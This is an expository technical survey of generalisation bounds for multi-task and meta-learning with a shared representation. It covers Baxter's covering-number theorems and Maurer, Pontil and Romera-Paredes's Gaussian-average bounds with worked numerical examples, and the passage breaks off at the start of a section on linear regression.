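# Generalisation bounds for multi-task and meta-learning with a shared representation, and how they fare when tasks barely overlap

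## Tasks, shared representations and what a generalisation bound says

Multi-task learning trains a machine-learning system on several related prediction problems at once, so that the data for each problem help with the others. Meta-learning, also known as learning to learn, uses past problems to make a new one learnable from few examples. Researchers have studied both since the 1990s, at first with small neural networks. Much of the theory consists of generalisation bounds, which are mathematical guarantees that a predictor's error on fresh data exceeds its error on the training data, or the best error attainable, by at most a stated amount. Most of the bounds for several problems assume that all the problems share one way of turning the raw input into a few useful features, and that each problem has its own simple rule for making predictions from those features.

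### One task

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) treats handwritten character recognition as a family of tasks, one to tell "A" from every other character, another to tell "B" from every other character, and so on. Formally, a task is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) together with a loss function. For the "A" task, x is an image, y is 1 if the image shows an "A" and 0 otherwise, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

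The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh draw from the task, which here means the share of future images it gets wrong. We can't compute the risk directly because we don't know the task's distribution, but we can compute the training error, which is the average loss on the n examples we have. Excess risk is the risk minus the risk of the best predictor in a chosen class, such as all neural networks of a certain architecture. If the best such network misclassifies 3% of images and the trained one misclassifies 5%, the excess risk is 0.02. A predictor can have a small excess risk and still perform badly if every predictor in the class does.

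A bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, where δ allows for an unlucky sample. How tight it is depends on n and on how rich the class is. If a predictor is fixed before the images are collected, its training error is an average of n independent losses and typically lies within about 1/√n of its risk. This can fail when the algorithm picks the predictor after looking at the data. Suppose the labels of 20 images are coin flips and the class holds a million unrelated predictors. Each predictor has one chance in 1,048,576 of matching all 20 labels, so more likely than not at least one has zero training error, even though its risk is one half. With 40 images, the chance that any predictor matches every label drops to about one in a million.

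This richness is called capacity, and it measures how many essentially different predictors a class contains. For a finite class, we can use the logarithm of the number of predictors. For infinite classes of yes/no predictors, the usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The benchmark is a single task learned from n examples with a predictor class of capacity C. The achievable excess risk is of order √(C/n) in general (the standard or slow rate), and of order C/n when some predictor in the class makes no mistakes (the fast rate). Reaching an excess risk of ε therefore takes about C/ε² examples at the slow rate and about C/ε at the fast rate. For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a million examples versus ten thousand.

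*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) closed the last gap in this benchmark for yes/no prediction. It constructs an algorithm whose excess risk is, apart from a term for the confidence level, at most a constant times √(L·C/n) + C/n, where L is the risk of the best predictor in the class. The bound moves from the slow rate to the fast one as L goes to zero. It matches an older lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this rate across the board. The constant in the theorem is 200 million. Results of this kind establish how error scales with C and n, but they don't give a useful numerical bound for someone with ten thousand images.

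Clean labels alone do not guarantee the fast rate. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study tasks in which the input fully determines the label but the class may contain no perfect predictor. If predictors in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, the required sample still grows as 1/ε². It grows at the fast rate, like 1/ε, only when there is a cap on the number of inputs on which any two predictors disagree.

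### Several tasks and one representation

Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, distinguish multi-task learning from meta-learning by where the tasks come from. In multi-task learning, the T tasks are fixed, and the algorithm must return an accurate predictor for each. In meta-learning, the tasks are drawn at random from a distribution, which Baxter named the environment, and the algorithm is judged on a new task drawn from that distribution. For example, training on 26 letters to get good detectors for those letters is multi-task learning, while training on them in order to learn a new character from a handful of images is meta-learning.

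In the model common to both, the predictor for task t is f_t(h(x)). The shared representation h maps an input of dimension d (the pixels) to k features, usually with k far smaller than d. The head f_t is a simple rule specific to task t, such as a weighted sum of the features followed by a threshold. Baxter's example of a good h is a preprocessing step that removes small rotations, shifts and changes of size from the image. This step helps with every character, so it doesn't need to be learned separately for each of the 26.

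Training is joint. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, write it as the minimisation, over one h and T heads together, of the average loss on all nT examples:

(1/nT) · Σ_t Σ_i loss( f_t(h(x_ti)), y_ti )

Here x_ti is the i-th input of task t and y_ti is its label. Multi-task learning keeps h and all the heads, while meta-learning keeps only h and, with h frozen, fits a new head to the m examples of the new task.

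### How the cost divides

The advantage of sharing comes down to bookkeeping. Write C(H) for the capacity of the class of representations and C(F) for the capacity of the class of heads. The joint problem has one h and T heads to determine, so its total capacity is roughly C(H) + T·C(F), and there are nT examples to determine them with. Put both into the single-task benchmark and the excess risk, averaged over the tasks, is of order

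√( (C(H) + T·C(F)) / nT ) = √( C(H)/(nT) + C(F)/n )

In the bound, the term for the representation shrinks as the total number of examples across all tasks grows. The term for each head depends on that task's own n examples, so adding other tasks does not reduce it. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, give the bound in this form, with a further √(C(F)/m) term for the head of a new task. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, describe the representation term as "amortized over the tasks".

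Suppose that C(H) = 10,000, C(F) = 10, every constant is 1, and the target excess risk is 0.1. Learning one letter alone then takes (10,000 + 10)/0.01, or about a million images. Training 26 letters jointly takes (10,000/26 + 10)/0.01, or roughly 39,500 images per letter. The total is 1,026,000 images, which is 2.5% more than one letter needs alone. Given a correct h, a new letter takes 1,000 images. Even with a million training tasks, each task would still need 1,000 images to learn its head.

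If the representation is much less complex than the heads, C(H)/(nT) is small compared with the heads' term even for a single task, so adding tasks barely tightens the bound. The gain from sharing is largest when h is a large network and the heads are small, which is how practitioners often use pretrained networks.

The formula measures distance only from the best predictor of the form f_t(h(x)), and forcing the tasks to share one h may rule out good predictors. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to dynamical systems, makes this loss explicit. Sharing across T tasks divides the dominant term by √T but adds an approximation error, which is small only when the tasks have their main directions of variation in common.

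The other limitation is that, in meta-learning, the T training tasks are themselves a sample from the environment, so part of the error generally shrinks only as T grows. For example, a thousand more images of each Latin letter give no information about which other characters the environment contains. Dividing the representation term by the full nT on a new task requires an extra assumption, task diversity: the training tasks together must cover every direction of the representation that the new task may need. Tripuraneni and colleagues include this in their bound as a factor that multiplies the representation term and grows as the training tasks cover the features less well.

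### Averages and worst cases

The analysis above controls the average risk over tasks, so the risk on one task can be high even when the average is low. If 26 letters have an average excess risk of 0.02, the total is 0.52, and in principle a single letter could account for all of it while the other 25 have zero excess risk.

If no task has negative excess risk, at most half of the tasks can have an excess of twice the average or more, and at most a tenth can have ten times the average or more. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, use this to build an algorithm for the stricter criterion, under which the worst task must also come within ε of its benchmark. The algorithm fits one predictor to an equal mixture of the tasks, tests it on each task, drops the tasks on which it does well (at least half of them), and repeats with the rest.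 The tests use up examples from every task, so the worst-task guarantee can require more data than the average one.

When tasks have different amounts of data, their average risk depends on how we weight them. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, distinguish a task-centric risk, which weights every task equally, from a sample-centric risk, which weights each task by its number of examples. If one task has 10,000 examples and an error of 2%, and another has 100 examples and an error of 30%, the task-centric risk is 16% and the sample-centric risk is about 2.3%. If each task is a customer, the task-centric risk suits a firm that wants to serve every customer well, while the sample-centric risk suits one that wants few mistakes in total. The two risks are equal when all tasks have the same number of examples.

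### Three things "overlap" can mean

People say that tasks overlap, or fail to, and mean quite different things by it.

Input overlap is how much the tasks' input distributions put weight on the same region of the input space. Baxter's letter tasks can overlap completely, since every detector may receive the same character images. Wang and colleagues call a common input distribution standard in the theory of representation transfer, and Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume one. The assumption is convenient but not strictly necessary. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) gives a bound that allows different input distributions and still divides the term for learning the representation by the number of tasks. Different input distributions can still share a region of the input space, however.

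Feature overlap is the extent to which different tasks use the same features. Tasks can share a representation h and still have little overlap. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (2022) requires only that each task's relevant features lie in the common set, so no feature has to matter to more than one task. For example, the "O" detector might use only curves and the "A" detector only diagonal strokes. A representation that includes both features would fit both tasks, but neither task would help much in learning the feature the other uses.

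**Same correct labels.** Under this assumption, the same function is the best predictor for every task. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) adopts this assumption and notes that it is stronger than assuming a common representation. The letter tasks violate it because an image of an "A" is a yes for one task and a no for the other 25. It would hold if every task were to spot an "A" and the tasks differed only in which post office scanned the images.

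Tasks can have almost any combination of these properties. The post-office tasks share their labels but may have quite different inputs. The letter tasks label the same inputs differently. Detectors for Latin letters and for Japanese characters would have nearly separate inputs but might both rely on strokes. A theorem that assumes one kind of overlap therefore does not necessarily apply to tasks that have only another kind.

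### When the task names are missing

The training objective contains the index t, so computing it requires task membership, a record of which task each example came from. Baxter's data are a table with one row per task, so an example's row identifies its task. Task membership can be missing at either of two points.

If the task identity is missing in training, the algorithm receives a single set of examples and cannot tell which head to fit to which. The obvious fallback is pooling, which trains one predictor as if everything came from a single distribution, but it works badly for the letters. Suppose we merge the 26 tasks in equal parts, with all letters equally common, and drop the record of which letter each label refers to. Any given image then has the label "yes" one time in 26, so the best single predictor answers "no" to everything. Its risk is low, at 1/26 or just under 4%, even though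 it never detects a letter.

If an input's task is unknown at test time, there may be no way to choose the right head, even if the algorithm has learned every head perfectly. Suppose the tasks are writers, the labels are digits, and one writer's "1" looks like another's "7". If the writer is unknown, that shape could be either digit. Hanashiro and colleagues distinguish a personalised setting, with one predictor per data source, from a centralised one, with a single predictor for all sources. Only the personalised setting requires knowing the source of each new input.

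How much the missing task names matter depends on how the tasks overlap. If the tasks agree on the correct labels, a single predictor can serve them all and the names are mostly unnecessary. If their inputs lie in separate regions, the input identifies the task, so one sufficiently rich predictor can treat each region differently. Missing names do harm when tasks share inputs but give them conflicting labels, as in the letters example. Input overlap is therefore a convenient assumption for learning h when the names are present, but it is also what makes their absence harmful.

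### Notation

The same few letters mean different things in different papers, so a formula copied from one paper into another can easily be wrong. The table fixes one meaning for each letter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Clashes to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of training tasks | n in Baxter and in Zakerinia and Lampert, t in Tripuraneni and colleagues, k in Hanashiro and colleagues |
| n | examples per training task | m in Baxter |
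| m | examples of a new task | n in Maurer and colleagues, who give new and old tasks the same sample size |
| d | dimension of the input | the VC dimension in Mathiasen and colleagues and in Hanashiro and colleagues |
| k | dimension of the representation | K in Maurer and colleagues, r in Tripuraneni and colleagues |
| h, from a class H | shared representation | f, from a class F, in Baxter |
| f_t, from a class F | head of task t | g, from a class G, in Baxter |
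| C(·) | capacity of a class | VC dimension, covering number or Gaussian average, depending on the paper |
| ε, δ | tolerated excess risk; probability that the guarantee fails | |

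## The general bounds: Baxter, and Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes

The formula √(C(H)/(nT) + C(F)/n) does not specify what C measures or what the tasks must have in common for it to hold. Baxter (2000) and Maurer and colleagues (2016) answered both questions for almost any class of representations and heads. Baxter counted predictors, and Maurer and colleagues measured how well features can fit random noise. Newer theory still starts from these two papers. For example, *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) treats Baxter's model as the classical account of meta-learning and the later bounds as the theoretical support for sharing a representation.

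### Counting predictors for T tasks

Baxter's learner chooses among hypothesis spaces, which are sets of predictors. In feature learning, each representation h gives one such set, all predictors f(h(x)) with f in F. A good h gives a set that contains a good predictor for every task.

The set of possible choices is usually infinite, so we count them only up to a tolerance ε. The learner outputs a list of T predictors, one per task, that share one h. For any T tasks, the distance between two lists of predictors is the expected absolute difference between their losses on a task, averaged over the T tasks. The covering number N_T(ε) is the smallest number of reference lists such that every list the learner could output lies within ε of one of them, for the worst possible choice of the T tasks. Its logarithm plays the role of C(H) + T·C(F).

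### A fixed set of tasks

Baxter's Theorem 4 covers multi-task learning. Suppose the number of examples per task satisfies

n ≥ max{ (64/(Tε²)) · ln(4·N_T(ε/16)/δ), 16/ε² }

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h and every choice of T heads has an average risk at most ε above its average training error. This holds for all of them at once, so it also holds for whichever one the training algorithm returns.

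At ε = 0.1, the theorem's minimum of 16/ε² is 1,600 examples per task, however simple the classes are. The other term is usually much larger. If the capacities from the letter example, 10,000 for the representation and 10 for each head, are logarithms of covering numbers, then with 26 letters and δ = 0.05 the theorem requires about 2.5 million images per letter. The rough calculation gave 39,500 because it set every constant to 1, including the 64.

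The proof has three steps:

1. Baxter imagines a second sample of the same size. If some list of predictors has a risk far above its training error, then the two samples probably disagree about that list too.
2. For each example in the first sample and its counterpart in the second, a coin flip decides whether they trade places. Both come from the same task, so the trade doesn't change their distribution. For a fixed list of predictors, the chance that the two samples still disagree by much shrinks exponentially in ε²nT.
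3. Adding up this small chance over the reference points extends the result from one list to all of them.

Step 2 is why all nT examples count towards the representation. It also allows the tasks to differ arbitrarily, because it swaps examples only within a task.

The floor of 16/ε² comes from a loose variance bound in step 1. That step requires the training error of a fixed list to be close to its risk at least half the time, and Baxter bounds the variance of the training error as if there were a single task. Averaging over T independent tasks makes the variance bound T times smaller, so the same argument gives a floor of 16/(Tε²), which is always below the capacity term.

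### From full sharing to none

How much the tasks help one another depends on how fast ln N_T grows with T. Baxter's Lemma 5 puts it between two limits:

ln N_1(ε) ≤ ln N_T(ε) ≤ T · ln N_1(ε)

Here N_1 counts the predictors for a single task, with h and f both free.

For the upper limit, we cover the single-task predictors separately for each of the T tasks, using N_1 reference points per task. Choosing one reference point for each task gives N_1^T possible reference lists. For any list of predictors, the nearest reference point on each task is at most ε away, so the average distance over the T tasks is also at most ε.

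For the lower limit, suppose all T tasks are the same. Any single predictor g can serve for all of them, so the list (g, …, g) lies within ε of some reference list. The average of the reference list's T entries is a single function, and its distance from g is at most the average of the entries' distances from g, which is at most ε. Averaging each of the N_T reference lists therefore gives N_T functions that cover the single-task class.

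At the lower limit, which is full sharing, T tasks have no more capacity than one, and the number of examples needed per task falls like 1/T. At the upper limit, the T in the numerator cancels the T in the denominator, and each task needs as many examples as it would alone. Adding tasks therefore never raises the capacity bound on n above its single-task value.

Unlike the definition above, Baxter's printed definition of the distance averages the losses over the T tasks before taking the absolute difference, so errors on different tasks can cancel. The upper half of the lemma still holds, but the lower half fails. An average of many independent losses barely varies, so a few constants come close to every list. With 100 tasks and ε = 0.1, ten constants cover any class, even one with millions of essentially different predictors for a single task. With enough tasks, Theorem 4 would then apply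 to classes that can memorise any set of labels, for which it is false. Taking the absolute difference task by task repairs the lemma, and the proof of Theorem 4 then works with the same constants.

### New tasks

Baxter's Theorem 2 covers meta-learning, and it needs enough tasks as well as enough examples. It uses a second covering number, N*(ε). Each h assigns to every task the lowest risk that any head can reach on top of it, and N* counts how many essentially different assignments the class H can produce, again in the worst case. The conditions are

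T ≥ max{ (256/ε²) · ln(8·N*(ε/32)/δ), 64/ε² }

n ≥ max{ (256/(Tε²)) · ln(8·N_T(ε/32)/δ), 64/ε² }

If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h, the best risk attainable with h on a new task is on average at most ε above h's training error on the old tasks. At ε = 0.1, the conditions require at least 6,400 tasks and 6,400 examples of each, or about 41 million examples in total.

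The 26 Latin letters are far fewer than 6,400 tasks, and the capacity term raises the requirement further. Baxter shows that N* is at most the covering number of the representations, so with the capacity of 10,000 used earlier, the theorem requires about 256 million characters. If the training error is zero, Baxter's condition is much milder. It scales with 1/ε, and its minimum at ε = 0.1 is 320 tasks.

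The guarantee concerns the best head for the new task, which the learner still has to find. That takes a further m ≥ (64/ε²) · ln(4·N_F(ε/16)/δ) examples, or 16/ε² if that is larger, where N_F counts only the predictors available on top of the chosen h. Without a learned h, N_1 would replace N_F in the formula.

Baxter suspected the requirement on T was loose. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, features trained on 400 Japanese characters worked well for some 2,600 characters they had never seen. The feature network had several hundred thousand weights, and the theorem requires a number of tasks at least proportional to the number of weights. Baxter could not prove that so many tasks are ever necessary. One possible source of looseness is that N* does not reflect how simple the heads are.

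### Neural-network features and a matching lower bound

For neural networks the covering numbers come down to counting weights. Suppose that h is a network with W weights and k outputs, and each head is a weighted sum of those outputs plus a constant, passed through a smooth squashing function. Baxter bounds the covering number by multiplying the number of reference points for the features by the number for each of the T heads, which gives

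ln N_T(ε) ≤ 2·((k + 1)·T + W) · ln(κ/ε)

The constant κ depends on how large the weights can be and how steep the squashing function is. Dividing by T gives a number of examples per task that grows like (k + 1 + W/T) ln(1/ε)/ε². This has the form O(a + b/T), where a corresponds to C(F) and b to C(H).

For W = 10,000 and k = 10, the arithmetic is the same as in the letter example, except that each head counts for 11 instead of 10. Both extremes of Lemma 5 are special cases here. If there is no feature network, W is zero and the per-task requirement doesn't depend on T. If the heads are fixed in advance, only W/T is left.

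An upper bound that falls with T doesn't prove that learning many tasks together takes fewer examples per task than learning one, because the bound might be looser for one task. Baxter (2020) notes in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* that such a proof needs a lower bound of the same form. That overview predates the 2000 paper despite its date, and the 2000 paper gives such a lower bound for yes/no predictors.

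The argument uses a version of the VC dimension for several tasks. Let V(T) be the largest n for which there is a table of inputs, with T rows of n, that the class can label in every possible way using one h and one head per row. Baxter proves that

n = (88/ε²) · [ 2·V(T)·ln(22/ε) + (1/T)·ln(4/δ) ]

examples per task are enough. In the other direction, for ε and δ below 1/64, any algorithm with fewer than about V(T)/(616·ε²) examples per task fails on some set of tasks. Failing here means that, with probability at least δ, its average risk is more than ε above the best attainable.

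The hard tasks behind the lower bound spread the probability evenly over the inputs in the table and make each label a coin flip with a slight bias one way or the other. The class can match any pattern of biases, so the learner has to estimate every one of them. Detecting a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, so each task needs about V(T)/ε² examples.

For networks with hard thresholds in place of the smooth squashing function, V(T) is at least about half of W/(2T) + k + 1, provided that k is at most the input dimension and the first hidden layer has at least k units. It is at most 2·(W/T + k + 1) times a logarithm of the network's size. V(T) therefore does scale as k + W/T for these networks, up to the logarithm, and extra tasks do reduce it. The agreement is only in scaling, since at ε = 0.01 the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of roughly 830,000.

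Aliakbarpour and colleagues tightened Baxter's bound in 2023. They define the VC dimension of the composite class as the largest number of (task, input) pairs that the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring the dependence on the confidence level, a total sample size nT of about this dimension divided by ε² is enough in general, without Baxter's extra factor of ln(1/ε). If some choice of h and heads makes no mistakes, about the dimension times ln(1/ε)/ε is enough. Even in this case, learning to a constant accuracy is impossible when nT is at most a quarter of the dimension.

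Each of Baxter's covering numbers takes the worst case over all input distributions, so the theorems hold without any input overlap. They apply equally to tasks that share the same images and to tasks whose inputs lie in separate subspaces. For the same reason, the bound can't improve when the actual inputs are easy. Even if the training images vary in only a few ways, the capacity still allows for images that vary in every possible way.

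### Gaussian averages

Maurer and colleagues replace the worst case with a quantity computed on the inputs that the learner has actually seen. Take all nT training inputs and a representation h. This gives k·n·T feature values. Now draw an independent standard normal number γ for each of them, multiply each feature value by its γ, and add everything up. The Gaussian average is the expected value of this sum for the h that makes it largest:

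G = E[ max over h in H of Σ_j Σ_t Σ_i γ_jti · h_j(x_ti) ]

The index j runs over the k features. (The paper uses a supremum, since a maximum need not exist.)

The γ's are noise, so G measures how well the class can fit noise. If H has only one member, there is nothing to choose and G is zero. If k = 1 and H contains just a feature with values ±1 and its negative, the learner can only pick the better sign, and G is about 0.8·√(nT). If H instead contains every pattern of +1s and −1s, each value can match the sign of its own noise term, and G is about 0.8·nT. As nT grows, G/nT goes to zero in the two-member case but stays at about 0.8 in the last one.

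G is of order √(nT) for many useful classes, as it is for the two-member class. Maurer and colleagues list kernel machines with smooth kernels, and compositions of these machines to any depth.

### Bounds for known tasks and for a new one

The theorems assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the prediction does. They also assume that changing the features by some distance changes a head's prediction by at most L times that distance. They don't require the best predictor to be good.

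For the T training tasks, Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the average excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

c₁·L·G/(nT) + c₂·Q·max_h ‖h(X)‖/(n√T) + √(8·ln(4/δ)/(nT))

- The representation term, with G in it, is the cost of finding h. If G is of order √(nT), the term is of order 1/√(nT), so it vanishes as T grows, even when each task has few examples.
- The head term is the cost of fitting T heads. Q is a Gaussian average for the heads, scaled by the distance between feature values, and ‖h(X)‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared feature values. For bounded features that root is of order √(nT), which makes the term of order 1/√n.
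- The last term allows for an unlucky draw of examples. It is usually small.

The numbers c₁ and c₂ are universal constants that the paper doesn't specify, so this theorem gives rates and no usable figures.

For a new task from the environment, with n examples of its own, Theorem 2 bounds the expected excess risk by

√(2π)·L·G/(T√n) + √(2π)·Q′·max_h √(E‖h(x)‖²/n) + √(8·ln(4/δ)/T)

Here Q′ is closely related to Q and equals it for linear heads. All the constants are explicit. The benchmark is demanding because it is the risk achieved by picking the best h with complete knowledge of the environment, and then the best head for each task.

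| Cost | Known tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the representation | 1/√(nT) | 1/√T |
| Fitting a head | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Unlucky draw | 1/√(nT) | 1/√T |

The 1/√T term for a new task comes from having only T tasks to judge h by. For a given h, the learner finds the lowest training error that a head can reach on each training task, then averages these T numbers. More examples per task make each number more precise, but the average is still over T draws. Maurer and colleagues give an extreme case in which every task consists of a single input with a single label. Drawing n examples from such a task gives n copies of the same pair, so n has no effect, and the problem is the same as learning one task from T examples.

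In the letter example, with T = 26 and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 1.16, which makes the bound vacuous because the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 3,500 tasks, within a factor of two of Baxter's minimum of 6,400. Later analyses avoid needing so many tasks by assuming task diversity.

By using Gaussian averages, these bounds avoid the logarithmic factor in Baxter's theorems, where covering at a finer and finer scale turns 1/√n into √(ln n/n). Covering numbers are still better when some choice of h and heads makes no mistakes, because they easily give the faster rate of ln(n)/n, which Maurer and colleagues say would be harder to get with their own technique. Baxter's setting is also more general, because a hypothesis space need not come from a feature map. Both papers assume that every training task has the same number of examples, a restriction that Zakerinia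 and Lampert removed in 2025.

The head term can be much smaller than 1/√n if the features are specific, meaning each is close to zero on most inputs. Suppose each feature equals 1 on 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Its root mean square is then 0.1, and the head term is a tenth of what it would be if every feature were always 1. Deep networks often have specific features, and the paper describes them as a promising case for the theory but does not analyse them.

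### Linear features

For example, suppose h is a projection, so that the k features are the coordinates of x along k perpendicular unit vectors, and each head is a weighted sum of these features with a weight vector of length at most B. Then L, Q and Q′ are all at most B.

What remains depends on the covariance of the inputs, pooled over all tasks, through two numbers. The trace norm ‖C‖₁ is the average squared length of an input. The operator norm ‖C‖_∞ is the average squared length along the single direction in which the inputs extend the most. Theorem 4 of Maurer and colleagues bounds the average excess risk on the known tasks by

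c₁·B·k·√(‖C‖₁/(nT)) + c₂·B·√(k·‖C‖_∞/n) + √(8·ln(4/δ)/(nT))

and their Theorem 5 bounds the excess risk on a new task by

√(2π)·B·( k·√(‖C‖₁/T) + √(k·‖C‖_∞/n) ) + √(8·ln(4/δ)/T)

In the representation terms and in the first bound, C is the covariance of the observed inputs. The head term for a new task uses the covariance in the environment.

The input dimension d doesn't appear in the bound. The trace norm appears in the representation term, which shrinks as T grows, and the smaller operator norm appears in the head term, which doesn't. The ratio of the trace norm to the operator norm acts as an effective dimension. If the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the trace norm is 1 and the operator norm is 1/d, so the ratio is d.

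With very many tasks, the head term is then of order B·√(k/(dn)), while the standard bound for learning a task alone is of order B/√n. Sharing improves the bound by a factor of √(d/k), or about 14 for d = 1,000 and k = 5. If the inputs already vary in only about k directions, sharing doesn't improve the bound. B has to grow like √d to keep the training error small, which cancels the d in the denominator of the head term. So with enough tasks, a higher dimension makes learning neither easier nor harder.

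These bounds don't require input overlap either. But if the inputs of different tasks extend in different directions, k directions may be too few for all of them, and then even the best attainable risk is high.

### When does the bound beat learning alone?

Maurer and colleagues test the new-task bound on a noiseless problem where they can compute everything. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each task has a hidden direction u, and the label is "yes" if the input makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with u. All the hidden directions lie in one unknown subspace of dimension k.

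The theorem needs a smooth loss, so they use one that charges 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a confident right one, and something in between for a right answer near the boundary. Longer weight vectors make the predictor more confident. With B = √d/(2ε) the best attainable loss is at most ε, but both B-dependent terms of the bound are proportional to 1/ε. The bound on the error rate for a new task is therefore

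ε + (√(2π)/(2ε))·S + √(8·ln(4/δ)/T), with S = k·√(d/T) + √(k/n)

With the best choice of ε, the first two terms sum to √(2·√(2π)·S). The paper gives √(√(2π)·S), which is too small by a factor of √2.

With d = 1,000, k = 5, n = 500 and T = 10⁸, the printed formula bounds the error rate by 0.54 and the corrected one by 0.76. A coin flip has an error rate of 0.5, so both bounds are uninformative even with a hundred million training tasks. More tasks barely help, because √(k/n) makes up most of S. With unlimited tasks, the corrected bound falls only to 0.71, and it drops below 0.5 only when n is more than about 400 times k, which is 2,000 examples per task for five features.

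To show that sharing beats learning alone, the bound also has to be smaller than what a single-task learner can achieve. For this the paper uses a lower bound that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2008. It applies to every algorithm that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, which includes all kernel methods but not, for example, the Lasso, a method that favours predictors using few coordinates. With n examples in d > n dimensions, such an algorithm has an error rate of at least

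(1/π)·( √((d − n)/d) − √(ln(1/δ)/d) )

This is because the n inputs span at most n of the d dimensions, and the data carry no information about the part of u outside their span. The table compares the two bounds at δ = 0.05, using the corrected constant.

| d | k | n | T | Shared representation: error at most | Learning alone: error at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 10⁸ | 0.76 | 0.21 |
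| 1,000 | 5 | 500 | unlimited | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 10¹¹ | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 100,000 | 10¹³ | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In the last two rows the theory proves that sharing wins. The last one needs 10¹⁸ labelled examples in total.

The paper shows where sharing provably wins for d = 10⁵, with up to 10¹¹ tasks and up to 10⁵ examples per task. The factor of √2 shrinks that region. Part of it remains with two features, but with five the corrected bound is above the lower bound everywhere in that range, so the proof needs still more tasks or dimensions.

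### The simulations

The simulations in the same paper use the half-space problem at a far smaller scale. The input dimension is 50, the hidden subspace has dimension 2 or 5, and T and n each run from 5 to 150 in steps of 5. For every combination, Maurer and colleagues train one model on all tasks jointly and a separate model for each task, test them on 1,000 fresh examples per task, and average the difference in error rate over 10 repetitions with new data.

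Gradient descent did not get stuck at a poor solution to the joint problem, though in principle it could have. The joint model's training error was always below 0.1 and averaged below 0.04. Consistent with the theory, joint training had its advantage when there were many tasks and few examples of each.

They also varied the set-up in two ways:

- **Wrong number of features.** With two true features and a model that allows five, the pattern was the same and the gain somewhat smaller. With five true features and a model that allows only two, performance suffered badly, though joint training still beat separate training in the same region.
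- **Noisy labels.** They added standard normal noise to the score before taking its sign. The score itself has a variance of 1, so this flips about a quarter of the labels. The pattern again stayed the same, with smaller differences.

For meta-learning, they kept the learned features and fitted heads for 50 new tasks from the same environment, with similar results. They also compared the learned features with the true ones, using a score that equals 1 when the two agree up to order and sign. As the representation term predicts, the learned features came close to the true ones even with few examples per task, as long as there were many tasks.

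The bound doesn't predict the size of the effect. Even at the corner of the grid with the most data, where T = n = 150 and k = 2, the bound for a new task is about 3, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Maurer and colleagues attribute the gap between the bound and the experiments to loose estimates in both the upper and the lower bound, and to applying a theorem built for noisy problems of unlimited dimension to a noiseless one with 50 dimensions. They think the shape of the theoretical region agrees very well with the experiments. The simulations support this claim about shape for these tasks, which share a subspace and have identical input distributions.

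A bound above the trivial value is called vacuous. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) reviews the line of bounds that began with Maurer's 2006 result for linear features, and finds that all of them are vacuous for models with more parameters than training examples, such as deep networks. The bounds that are non-vacuous for these models are of a different type, called PAC-Bayesian, and depend on the particular network that training produces.

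## Linear regression with a common subspace and a common input distribution

For a new task, the bound of Maurer and colleagues includes a 1/√T term for learning the representation, however many examples each training task has. Later work first removed this term for linear regression. The model is simple enough that we can work out the error up to constants and logarithms, and identify which assumptions let the error from learning the representation fall with all nT examples.

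### The model and a count of its unknowns

Task t has a coefficient vector β_t with d entries, and its labels are y = β_t·x plus noise of variance 1. All T coefficient vectors lie in one unknown k-dimensional subspace. If the columns of the d × k matrix B form an orthonormal basis of this subspace, then β_t = B·w_t for some vector w_t with k entries. The shared representation is h(x) = Bᵀx, and w_t is the head for task t. Maurer and colleagues used such a subspace for classification, while here the labels are real numbers and the loss is the squared error.

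For example, suppose each task is to predict rents in one city from 1,000 measurements of each flat. In every city the rent depends on the same five combinations of measurements, such as overall size or distance from the centre, but each city weights them differently.

If the inputs have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, the excess risk of an estimate is its squared distance from β_t. This gives the fast rate despite the noisy labels, because the distance shrinks like 1/√n and its square like 1/n. Least squares on one task has an excess risk of about d/n, the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples. Joint training has kd unknowns in B, kT in the heads, and nT examples, so the same count gives

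kd/(nT) + k/n

With d = 1,000, k = 5 and n = 50, a city on its own has an excess risk of 1,000/50 = 20. The joint count is 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 with T = 10 cities and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 with T = 1,000. If β_t has length 1, always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1, so neither 20 nor 10.1 is useful. The joint count drops below 1 at 112 cities. It never drops below k/n = 0.1, so sharing improves on learning alone by at most a factor of d/k = 200. With five cities or fewer there is no gain, because any five vectors lie in some five-dimensional subspace and the assumption rules nothing out.

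This count doesn't show that an algorithm can find the subspace. A single city's regression has 50 examples and 1,000 unknowns, so it doesn't even have a unique solution.

### Finding the subspace

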